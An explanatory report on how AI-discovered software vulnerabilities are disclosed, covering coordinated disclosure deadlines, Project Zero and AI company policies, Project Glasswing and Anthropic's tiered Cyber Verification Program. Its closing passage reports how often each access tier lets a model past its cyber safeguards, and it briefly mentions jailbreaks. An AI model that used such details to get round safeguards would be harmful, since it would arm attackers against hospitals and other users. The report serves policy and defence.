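# Public and Limited Disclosure of AI-Enabled Cyber Risks

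## What counts as disclosing an AI cyber risk, and to whom?

In computer security, disclosure means telling someone about a weakness that an attacker could use. People used to find these weaknesses by reading code or with fairly simple automated tools. AI models now find them in large numbers, and some models can also write programs that use them to break into systems. A company that builds such a model learns of weaknesses in other people's software that the software's makers and users don't know about, and it must decide whom to tell, how much and when.

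Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a flaw in the code of a program that hospitals use to keep patient records. The flaw would let an outsider read or change the records. A security researcher at the company confirms it, but neither the hospitals nor the firm that makes the program knows about it. The company could tell only that firm, or it could also alert the hospitals, the contractors who guard their networks, or a government agency. It could also post a public notice. The company also has to consider the model itself, because a model that found this flaw will probably find others in programs it has not yet been given.

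### A flaw, a capability or an incident

The mistake in the records program is a *vulnerability*, which is a flaw in software, hardware or a cryptographic method that an attacker could use. A flaw belongs to a product, and the product usually has a maker who can repair it. Once every hospital has installed the repair, knowing about the flaw is of little further use to an attacker. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes one exception, a weakness in every AI classifier that developers train by gradient descent, the standard method. No single vendor could fix it, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which wrote the guide and has coordinated disclosures since 1988, could not tell which products contained it.

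The company also knows what its model can do in general. A patch can't remove a capability, so hospitals and software makers can only prepare for it, such as by fixing flaws faster or retiring old systems. Disclosing a capability doesn't require naming any specific flaw. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. Their statement did not specifically cite classified sources or methods, according to the news site CyberScoop.

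A list of the flaws a model has found does not disclose how capable the model is. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it published striking examples of what the model had found. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published in Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that readers could not tell how often the model had raised false alarms. The false alarm rate matters because an attacker can act directly on the output of a model that is nearly always right, but still needs an expert to sort the output if most of the findings are mistaken.

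*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, defines an *incident* as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. An incident occurs if a criminal uses the company's model to break into a hospital, or if the model breaks in on its own during a test. In either case the hospital needs to be told, even if the break-in relied on an old, well-known flaw.

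Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. They put "capabilities of concern" in a separate category from vulnerabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also separates information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, while reporting is triggered by a specific event and runs one way, usually from a company to an authority. The paper's reason for separating them is that companies will share less if sharing a worrying test result creates a legal duty to report. The distinction is sound, though the Forum represents companies that would bear such duties and can be expected to favour narrow ones.

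The words "vulnerability" and "flaw" can be confusing here. When the Forum's members share "vulnerabilities", they mean weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues likewise use "flaw" for faults in AI systems. In the hospital example, however, the flaw is in the records program, and the model is only used to find it.

### From a finding to an installed patch

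The flaw in the records program is a *zero-day* until the program's maker has fixed it. The maker may not know of the flaw or may still be working on a fix. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses the flaw to gain access or do harm. A flaw can exist for years without an exploit, but people worry that the same recent AI model may be able to both find a flaw and produce an exploit for it.

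The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) divides the handling of a flaw into seven phases. Someone finds the flaw and reports it to the maker. The maker checks the report, ranks it against other work, and prepares a remedy, ideally a *patch*, which is a software change that repairs the flaw. The last two phases are the public announcement and the deployment of the remedy on the systems that need it. Before the announcement, those who know may agree on an *embargo*, a period in which they keep the flaw secret. An embargo can fail because of a leak, which becomes more likely with every party added and every week that passes, or because someone else discovers the flaw independently.

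The announcement often includes a *CVE identifier*, a number from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, so that everyone knows which flaw is meant. For example, CVE-2026-55084 is a flaw in DHIS2, an open-source program for health data, that could let an attacker insert commands into a database query. Claude found it, and Anthropic lists it as high severity. A flaw can have a CVE number even if no patch exists.

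A patch protects only the systems that have installed it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used products, describes an earlier delay called the "upstream patch gap". For example, the maker of a chip driver may have a fix ready before the phone companies that use the driver have added it to their own updates. Hospitals also have reason to worry about delays in fixing the devices they use, because a flaw in an embedded device may require new firmware or a replacement device, and CERT/CC expects neither to happen quickly, if at all.

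Anthropic's running tally of flaws its models have found in open-source software gives an idea of how many can go unreported or unpatched. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the software's maintainers, more than half of them without the firms' review. To its knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 flaws, about one in eight of those reported. Many reports were recent and patches take time, so the number patched will rise. Still, at that point Anthropic and a scattering of maintainers knew of several thousand flaws with no known patch.

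### Audiences and levels of detail

According to CERT/CC, coordinating a disclosure essentially means repeatedly asking what to do with the knowledge and "who else needs to know what, and when?" Its *Disclosure Choices* describes four common answers. Under no disclosure, everything stays private. Under private disclosure, the maker tells its own customers. Limited disclosure gives the public part of the information, and full disclosure gives it everything, typically including exploit code. A company can choose how widely to share the information, which private disclosure restricts, separately from how much detail to share, which limited disclosure restricts.

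The table compares the two. A "limited circle" is a group of selected companies, agencies or researchers who learn something before the public does.

| Who learns it | That a risk exists | Which systems it affects | How the flaw works | A working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The product's maker** | Too little to repair anything | Knows where to start looking | Can usually write a patch | Can confirm the flaw and test the patch |
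| **A limited circle** | Can set aside staff and money | Can watch or isolate those systems before a patch exists | Can build defences; any member could leak the details | Can test the defences; a leak would arm attackers at once |
| **A government** | Can plan and press others to act | Can warn the operators concerned | Can judge the danger itself; could also use the flaw for spying | Can verify the danger, or attack, with little further work |
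| **The public** | Can demand action but protect little | Users can look out for the patch; attackers learn where to search | Researchers can check the claim; attackers can begin an exploit | Anyone can test a system or attack one |

Much actual practice falls outside the two options people often argue about, secrecy (the top left of this table) and publication (the bottom right). When Google Project Zero (2019) finds a flaw, it sends the maker a detailed technical description. Since July 2025 it has also told the public, within about a week, that it has filed a report. The notice names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the maker's deadline. Willis calls the scheme "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". On 3 November 2026 Google Project Zero's public list had 44 open reports and six more whose deadline had passed. One entry records a report to Apple on 30 October about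 "Image Codecs" and gives no other detail about the flaw.

Until Anthropic tells a maintainer about a flaw, it publishes only a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but anyone who later receives the report can recompute the hash and check that it matches. *About this dashboard* explains that Anthropic publishes severity ratings once the maintainer has the report, and names the project only when the disclosure period closes. During that period, Anthropic's readers can learn how serious a flaw is but not which product has it, whereas Project Zero names the product and withholds the severity. A phone company that builds on the product can act on Project Zero's notice. A hospital can't use Anthropic's notice to protect itself, though it can learn that serious flaws are awaiting repair somewhere.

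An organization can also warn the public about a risk while sharing the method with almost no one. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in internet cryptography, but withheld the method. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government before the announcement.

A bare warning can still do harm. CERT/CC cautions that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give adversaries an advantage until the remedy arrives. Willis answers that his team releases nothing that would materially help anyone find the flaw, and that nobody is surprised anymore that software has flaws. His answer is convincing for Apple's image software, which is large and which attackers study anyway, but weaker for a small firm's records program that few outsiders have examined. For a program like that, the product's name may be most of what an attacker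 was missing, especially if the attacker has a capable model to search it for flaws.

### Access to a model and information about it

Having access to a model means being able to run it, which is different from having information about what it can do or what it has found. Public argument tends to merge the two, so a demand for openness sounds like a demand to release the model. Schneier and Lie separate them. They want companies to share far more data, and they note that this need not mean making powerful models widely available.

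Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, shows that findings can be shared without giving recipients access to the model. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers or the general public, provided they followed responsible disclosure norms (Quartz, 2026). The change did not give these outsiders access to the model, so a maintainer could learn from a partner about a flaw in their own project but could not use the model themselves.

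Access is the more powerful of the two, because whoever can run the model can produce new information without asking anyone. It is also harder to take back. A company can close an account on its own service, but it cannot withdraw an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once an open-weight model can find the flaw in the records program, the AI company's silence about that flaw protects the hospitals much less. How close that point is is disputed. Schneier and Lie report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models.

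### Two fears

People who favor withholding details worry that publishing them would help attackers. A description of how a flaw works spares an attacker the work of finding it, and an exploit spares him nearly all the remaining work, while defenders still have to obtain a patch, test it and install it on every machine. In a hospital, that can mean taking equipment out of use. Policies that cover AI-found flaws reflect this concern. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) governs reports to software makers, including reports of flaws found with AI. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

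People who favor publishing more fear that silence harms those who aren't told about a flaw. A hospital cannot disconnect a program that it does not know is dangerous. If one party could find the flaw, another can too, and the hospital may then face an attacker who knows more than it does. Advocates of full disclosure add that publicity makes vendors act and lets other researchers confirm the finding. CERT/CC observes that vendors sometimes prefer silence because it spares them bad press. It adds that data on how well non-disclosure works are hard to get because the flaws are hidden.

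Schneier and Lie accept that Anthropic appears to be acting responsibly, and they see its refusal to release Mythos Preview as evidence that it is serious. But they object that a private company was choosing alone which parts of critical infrastructure to defend first, and that when it misses something in the software of a hospital or a power grid, the harm falls on people "who never had a say".

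How much weight each fear deserves depends on what the company has to disclose. Publishing a flaw creates an acute danger, but most of it passes as patches spread. The case for keeping a general warning about a capability from the public is much weaker, because the warning doesn't show attackers how to obtain that capability, though a detailed account of how researchers drew it out of the model might. After an incident, the attacker already knows what happened, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from other possible victims. Flaws that nobody can repair soon are the hard cases. When an embargo ends, a hospital whose equipment will never receive a patch learns only that it must isolate or replace the device, and attackers may learn of the flaw on the same day.

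## How are software flaws normally disclosed, and what changes when AI finds them?

Most researchers who find a flaw today tell the product's maker privately and give a date on which they will publish, a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. It grew out of two older practices, keeping flaws secret until the maker acted and publishing them immediately, which had both disappointed people who relied on them.

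### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early years of computer networks, people who found software flaws told the maker privately and waited for a fix. From 1988 they could also report flaws to CERT/CC, which checked each report, alerted the maker and published the details once a fix was available. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) explains that this worked badly because CERT/CC would not publish without a fix, so a flaw stayed unpublished if its maker did nothing. Some makers threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Frustrated researchers began posting their findings on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with code that demonstrated the attack. Makers then hurried to produce patches, but criminals also read the lists.

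In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed this openness for a run of computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) wrote that worms such as Code Red and Nimda had caused billions of dollars of damage within a year, and that the security community had supplied the "blueprints". Schneier replied that attackers had sometimes known of a flaw for months or years before the software's maker did, and that Microsoft found it easier to suppress news of flaws than to fix them. Schneier also had a commercial interest, as the founder of a security company.

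Schneier described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, and jumps when someone writes a tool that unskilled attackers can use. It falls after a patch is released, but never to zero, because many machines go unpatched. He called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". People who keep a flaw secret are trying to keep the danger low, while people who publish it are trying to shorten the time it lasts.

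In practice the two camps' positions were fairly close. Microsoft proposed a 30-day secrecy period. Schneier wanted researchers to tell makers that they would publish in a few weeks, and then do so. He thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use exploits, and he opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control.

CERT/CC (2000) changed its policy, announcing that from 9 October of that year it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses the 45-day deadline. CERT/CC considers this hard enough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also thinks that if nobody published responsibly, frustrated researchers would publish on their own to force software makers to act. It allows more time when a repair means changing a technical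 standard or a core part of an operating system, and less when attackers are already using the flaw. Before publishing, it may tell the makers, trusted experts, its sponsors and any critical infrastructure sites it believes to be at risk.

Giving software makers advance notice of a flaw became normal, but Schneier, in *Debating Full Disclosure*, argues that this is a good idea only as long as makers face the threat of full disclosure. Google's researchers came to a similar view from experience. They had let makers choose the publication date for over a decade, and according to Google Project Zero, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore set a 90-day deadline. From 2021, if the maker released a patch in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing details so that users could install it. A maker about to release a patch could get a 14-day extension.

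By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of the 2,131 flaws subject to the deadline without a patch. It also reports that one maker's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It doesn't name either maker, and both might have improved anyway. The low number of missed deadlines is better evidence, since it shows that makers can usually meet a date somebody else sets.

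### Why the best deadline lies between zero and never

Ashish Arora and his co-authors built the standard economic model of this arrangement, which *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises. In the model, a coordinator chooses how long to withhold the flaw from the public, and the vendor (the product's maker) chooses when to ship a patch. The best deadline for society is long enough for the vendor to finish the patch but short enough to make it hurry. Without a deadline, the vendor has too little reason to hurry, because it pays for a rushed repair itself while its customers suffer much of the harm from a late one.

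A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *T* be the day of publication and *p* the day of the patch. While the flaw is secret, it does *s* units of harm a day, caused by attackers who found it on their own. Once it is public and unpatched, it does *d* units a day, and *d* is larger. If everyone installs the patch at once, then

total harm = *s* × *p* when the patch comes before the deadline, and *s* × *T* + *d* × (*p* − *T*) when it comes after.

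Suppose *s* is 1 and *d* is 10. The vendor needs 40 days if it drops other work, takes 200 days if nobody presses it, and otherwise uses whatever time the deadline allows.

| Deadline | Day of the patch | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 40 | 400 |
| 20 days | 40 | 220 |
| 40 days | 40 | 40 |
| 90 days | 90 | 90 |
| Never publish | 200 | 200 |

The best deadline here is the shortest one the vendor can meet. A slightly longer deadline does little harm, but a slightly shorter one does more because it gives attackers the details while users have no patch. A deadline of 20 days does even more harm than permanent secrecy.

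Users don't install patches immediately, and later models account for this. In a model by Choi and co-authors, which Landolt and colleagues also describe, an update protects only the people who install it, while the disclosure helps attackers find the flaw. Canann's model adds a profit-seeking attacker. In that model, disclosure improves welfare only if flaws are so cheap to find that the attacker would attack even without disclosure, and enough users still patch.

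According to Landolt and colleagues, Eric Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software substantially better, and he questioned whether the benefit outweighs the exposure after disclosure. His doubt applies to whether people should look for flaws at all, as well as to when they should disclose them. If a program contains thousands of flaws, removing fifty may leave attackers with plenty to choose from, and each announcement endangers people who patch late.

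Whether publishing a flaw helps or harms users depends largely on whether someone else would have found it. Publishing a flaw that nobody else would have found creates a danger, but if an attacker would have found it a month later, publishing saves users from an attack without warning. Google Project Zero also claims that published details help engineers redesign software to eliminate whole classes of flaw, whether or not anyone else would have found the original one. Counting the flaws that remain in one product could easily miss this benefit.

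### Meltdown and Spectre

The simple model has one vendor, but fixing some flaws requires many companies to act together. In January 2018 the public learned of Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of computer processors that could let a program read data it was not authorized to access. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, while Spectre affected nearly all modern processors. Google Project Zero had reported the problem to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Operating system developers and cloud companies also had to work on the repairs, so the embargo lasted far beyond 90 days. Project Zero lists it at 216 days, the longest of ten exceptions in 2,103 cases.

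The limited group told in advance eventually included Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some developers of the Linux operating system. Many smaller cloud companies and the US government were left out. Intel had told some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but the US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws only when the public did.

The companies had planned to announce the flaws on 9 January. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed an unusually urgent change to the core of the operating system and began to guess the reason. The technology news site The Register reported the story on 2 January, and the companies went public the next day, before some patches were ready. Leaders of a House committee then wrote to the companies to ask how they had decided on the embargo and how it had affected companies left out of it.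 At a Senate hearing that July, senators objected that Chinese companies had apparently learned of the flaws before the US government did, which could have let the Chinese government exploit them first.

By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with affected third parties. It says that sharing under embargo has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about whom to include. The Meltdown embargo did leak, and the choice of whom to include was hard to defend. Even so, three chip designers probably could not have fixed the problem alone, and probably nobody could have fixed it within 90 days.

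### When many people can find the same flaw

Landolt and colleagues, who model the timing of AI releases, name three conditions for coordinated disclosure to give defenders a head start. Attackers must not already know of the flaw. The software's maker must patch it before anyone else rediscovers it. Once the patch is out, attackers must take longer to build an exploit from it than users take to install it.

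AI threatens the first two conditions because people who use similar models to examine the same program may find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more frequent as models improve. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero likewise writes that a flaw reported today poses "a much higher immediate risk to users" than one reported a year ago. Both teams are well placed to notice such a change, but neither gives a rate, so outsiders can't tell how large it is.

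More rediscovery means more harm during the secret period. In the invented example, suppose *s*, the daily harm during that period, rises from 1 to 8. A 90-day deadline then causes 720 units of harm, more than the 400 from immediate publication. The best deadline is still 40 days, with 320 units, because the vendor can't work any faster. Rediscovery is therefore a good reason to shorten a generous deadline, but not to less time than the vendor needs. It also weakens Rescorla's objection, since a flaw that others will soon find is worth repairing even if many more remain.

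The third condition concerns the patch. An attacker can compare the old version of a program with the repaired one, and the difference often reveals the flaw. Landolt and colleagues report that the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Silvanovich treats it as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that assumption, withholding details for 30 days after a patch hides little from attackers and may give users a false sense of safety.

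Project Zero therefore ended its old rule on 13 November 2026. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists, and it will cut the period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. A maker that ships a patch on day 89 now has one day before the details come out, compared with 30 days under the old rule. A maker that patches on day 10 gains time, because the details now stay private until day 90 instead of day 40, unless it asks for earlier publication.

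AI also increases the number of reports. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Anthropic's 5,087 reports by early November 2026 went to 680 open-source projects, an average of about seven each. The people who maintain open-source code are often volunteers. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up" under Project Zero's new policy.

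The makers that Project Zero consulted also worried that an abrupt change could expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They thought makers might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones reported by others, and that a maker that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. For these reasons, Project Zero phased in the change.

On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's page for the year listed fix times for 57 flaws. Software makers had fixed 19 of them within 30 days, and 21 had taken more than 60. At that pace, about two-thirds would have become public before they were fixed under the 2028 rule. Project Zero has long argued that publishing unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because there are few such cases and turning a report into a working attack takes substantial further work. Shorter deadlines could increase the number of cases, and AI models are reducing the work.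 The new schedule will protect users only if makers fix flaws much faster, which Project Zero hopes it will push them to do.

### What AI companies promise to makers

The policies of Anthropic and OpenAI differ most over deadlines.

| Policy | When it publishes an unfixed flaw | If attackers already use the flaw | Room for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CERT/CC** | 45 days after the report | Likely sooner | Longer for changes to standards or core components |
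| **Silvanovich, for Project Zero** | 90 days, falling to 60 in 2027 and 30 in 2028 | Google's separate policy, with a 7-day deadline | Rare exceptions, as for Meltdown |
| **Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027** | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days, with 7 more on request | 14 days if a fix is under way; longer for exceptionally complex repairs |
| **OpenAI** | No fixed date | May publish without the maker's consent | At OpenAI's discretion |

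Until the end of 2026, Anthropic's deadline is 90 days. The time it waits after a patch before publishing full technical details will fall from 45 days to 30. Anthropic thus still sees value in a delay that Project Zero has abandoned. If exploits do follow patches within hours, Project Zero is right about skilled attackers who target popular products. The delay may still hold back people who would copy a published method but would not study a patch.

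The two teams also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find the flaw. The invented example supports her, since multiplying both kinds of harm by ten doesn't change the best deadline. But the example contains only one flaw. A maintainer with fifty reports has to choose which to fix first, and Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws at least gives those priority. Project Zero needs this distinction less because it reports only flaws of substantial severity.

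Under Anthropic's policy, a human researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before the company reports it. Anthropic labels findings that came from AI, includes a candidate patch where it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, a free service that sends results directly to maintainers who have signed up.

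Anthropic has not always enforced its deadline. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten unpublished findings that were more than 90 days old, and 168 more that would reach that age within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity findings were overdue. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and said it would publish these reports from 1 January 2027. The leniency may have helped some overworked volunteers. But if Schneier is right that advance notice works only under threat of publication, software makers will learn to ignore deadlines that Anthropic doesn't enforce.

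Some repairs can't meet any of these dates. For critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard, Anthropic says it will agree on a timeline with the vendor, and it sets no upper limit. This exception makes sense because publishing a flaw in a hospital device that nobody can yet repair would mostly help attackers. But an attacker can use a model to find that flaw as easily as one in a web browser, and the hospital may know nothing about it during the extra months. CERT/CC's practice of warning at-risk infrastructure sites before it tells the public would reduce this problem. Silvanovich urges makers to prepare protections other than patches, since defenders may not find a flaw first. Disabling the affected part of a program is one such protection.

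OpenAI introduced a policy for reporting flaws it finds in other makers' software in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), because it expected coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. OpenAI keeps reports private by default and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. A security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system before OpenAI sends it. The company may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the maker can't be reached or has not acted with appropriate diligence, if the law requires it, or if it considers publication essential to protect itself, its users or the public. It may also report a flaw to a government agency or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

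This flexibility suits a small project that needs more time, but it resembles the arrangement that failed before 2000, in which makers faced no deadline. OpenAI keeps the right to publish when a maker stalls, but makers can't predict when it will. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected product and, if so, alerts its own teams. Project Zero generally keeps its reports from the rest of Google until publication, even when Google relies on the software. An AI company that finds thousands of flaws could gain a considerable private advantage by protecting itself first.

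### Announcing that a flaw exists

Project Zero's early notices, which name a product but don't describe its flaw, are meant to shorten the upstream patch gap. Willis hopes they will lead phone companies and others who build on a product to talk more with its maker. He concedes that the notices may bring only unwelcome attention to makers whose products no other company builds on, but says these makers account for a minority of Project Zero's reports.

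A commenter in the forum thread *Policy and Disclosure* (2025) pointed out that small open-source projects may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could plausibly concern security. An attacker who knows that a fix is coming can therefore watch the public code, pick out the fix and write an exploit before users have the update. An anonymous forum post is weak authority, but the reasoning is sound, and the problem matters more now that a model can examine every change within minutes after it appears.

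The notices make delays visible, including Google's own. Of the six overdue flaws that Google Project Zero listed on 3 November 2026, five were in Android or Google's Pixel phones. The list is much less useful for judging whether repairs reach users sooner, because the date on which the first known user device received protection is listed as "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws with a fix time.

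## How do AI companies give a limited circle early access?

An AI company that reports a flaw to a product's maker can also let the maker run the model that found it, so that the maker can search the rest of its code before attackers have a similar model. A limited circle has *early access* when it uses a model before its general release. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran access programmes for defenders in 2026. Anthropic began by choosing about 50 organisations, while OpenAI invited people who do security work to apply. By the end of the year, their arrangements had become much alike.

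### Project Glasswing

The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview about two weeks before its launch, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft post in which Anthropic warned that such models would exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It had already briefed senior US officials, including some at the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. MeriTalk reported that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, not from training specifically for that purpose. Other developers were pursuing the same improvements.

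Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Most of the named partners supply software, hardware or online services, so one fix to their code can protect many customers.

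Partners could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws. They could also examine compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure devices such as laptops and servers, and run *penetration tests*, simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations to help maintainers cope with the change.

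In return, partners were to share information and good practice with one another, but only "to the extent they're able". Until May, they also had to keep their findings within the programme. Anthropic made a firmer commitment to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the repairs it could disclose.

The April announcement included no security conditions for partners, although anyone who stole a partner's login could have used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. When Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June, it said every new member would first have to meet its security requirements, but it did not list them.

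The June expansion added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included organisations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, which the first group had not covered well. Anthropic selected organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a single hospital would affect far fewer, but an attack on the maker of a records program used in many countries might affect that many. Many of the new members were vendors or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on.

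Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic published neither its calculations nor a list of the new members. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those given access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The newspaper also listed 14 countries, including Australia, Germany, India and Japan, but Anthropic declined to confirm the list, according to IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ*.

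### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic wanted defenders to have a lead because it expected attackers to get similar models soon. In June it forecast that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for the security company Corridor, had told Platformer in April that he thought open-weight models would match the leading models at finding flaws in about six months.

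Anthropic published no calculation behind its forecast, and a company that sells security tools gains when customers feel rushed. But the forecast also limits how much benefit Anthropic can claim from withholding Mythos Preview, because withholding it doesn't stop attackers from using another company's model. The delay helps only to the extent that members repair their systems in the meantime.

Anthropic also lacked safeguards that would stop attackers without hindering defenders. To its knowledge, no other developer had such safeguards in June. A hospital checking that a patch works may ask for the same exploit as a criminal, and the request alone may not show which one sent it. Anthropic therefore planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model from its Opus series, and to release Mythos-level capabilities generally once the safeguards were strong enough.

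OpenAI set a precedent for holding a model back in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but published only a small version. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

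OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 gave researchers time to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text, but nobody could use that time to fix the world's vulnerability to fake news. Glasswing's members, by contrast, could use the withheld Mythos model to find and fix specific flaws. OpenAI also eventually published GPT-2's parameters, while Anthropic offers Mythos only as an online service and can still withdraw it.

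### From invitation to application

Anthropic widened access in steps. In August it offered the cyber capabilities of a later model, Mythos 5, through the products of security companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Two months earlier, the US government had ordered the suspension of all access to Mythos 5 and a related model. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws and to make critical infrastructure more secure.

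On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the programme had previously loosened safeguards for vetted security teams on the company's Opus and Sonnet models, but not on Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Approved members face fewer blocks on the newer Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with the reduction depending on which of three tiers they belong to.

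The lowest tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Defense Access, covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. It is open to organisations and individuals on any paid plan. Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. This makes a model family that about 50 organisations could use in April available to individual researchers who pass the check.

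Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit writing. Only organisations can apply, and each may have up to 75 users. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and must show evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Specialized Access, with up to 25 users per organisation, is for authorised attacks on systems such as those used for power grids, flight and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

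Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. A hospital's security team would normally apply for Defense Access, and if the hospital hires an outside firm to test its network, that firm must submit its own application. Former Glasswing members moved straight into the top tier and needed no new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). A new applicant has to list the activities it can't carry out in the Red Team tier.

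The merged programme has published security conditions, which Glasswing lacked at its launch. Organisations in the upper two tiers must use phishing-resistant login methods, work on devices they control, limit outgoing network connections and run background checks on staff. Anthropic's software enforces some rules, such as those on access keys. For others, including background checks, Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they comply. Anthropic also stores members' data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. It forbids members in every tier from committing extortion, knocking services offline or causing physical damage.

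Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested how much each tier unlocks by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges that required it to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

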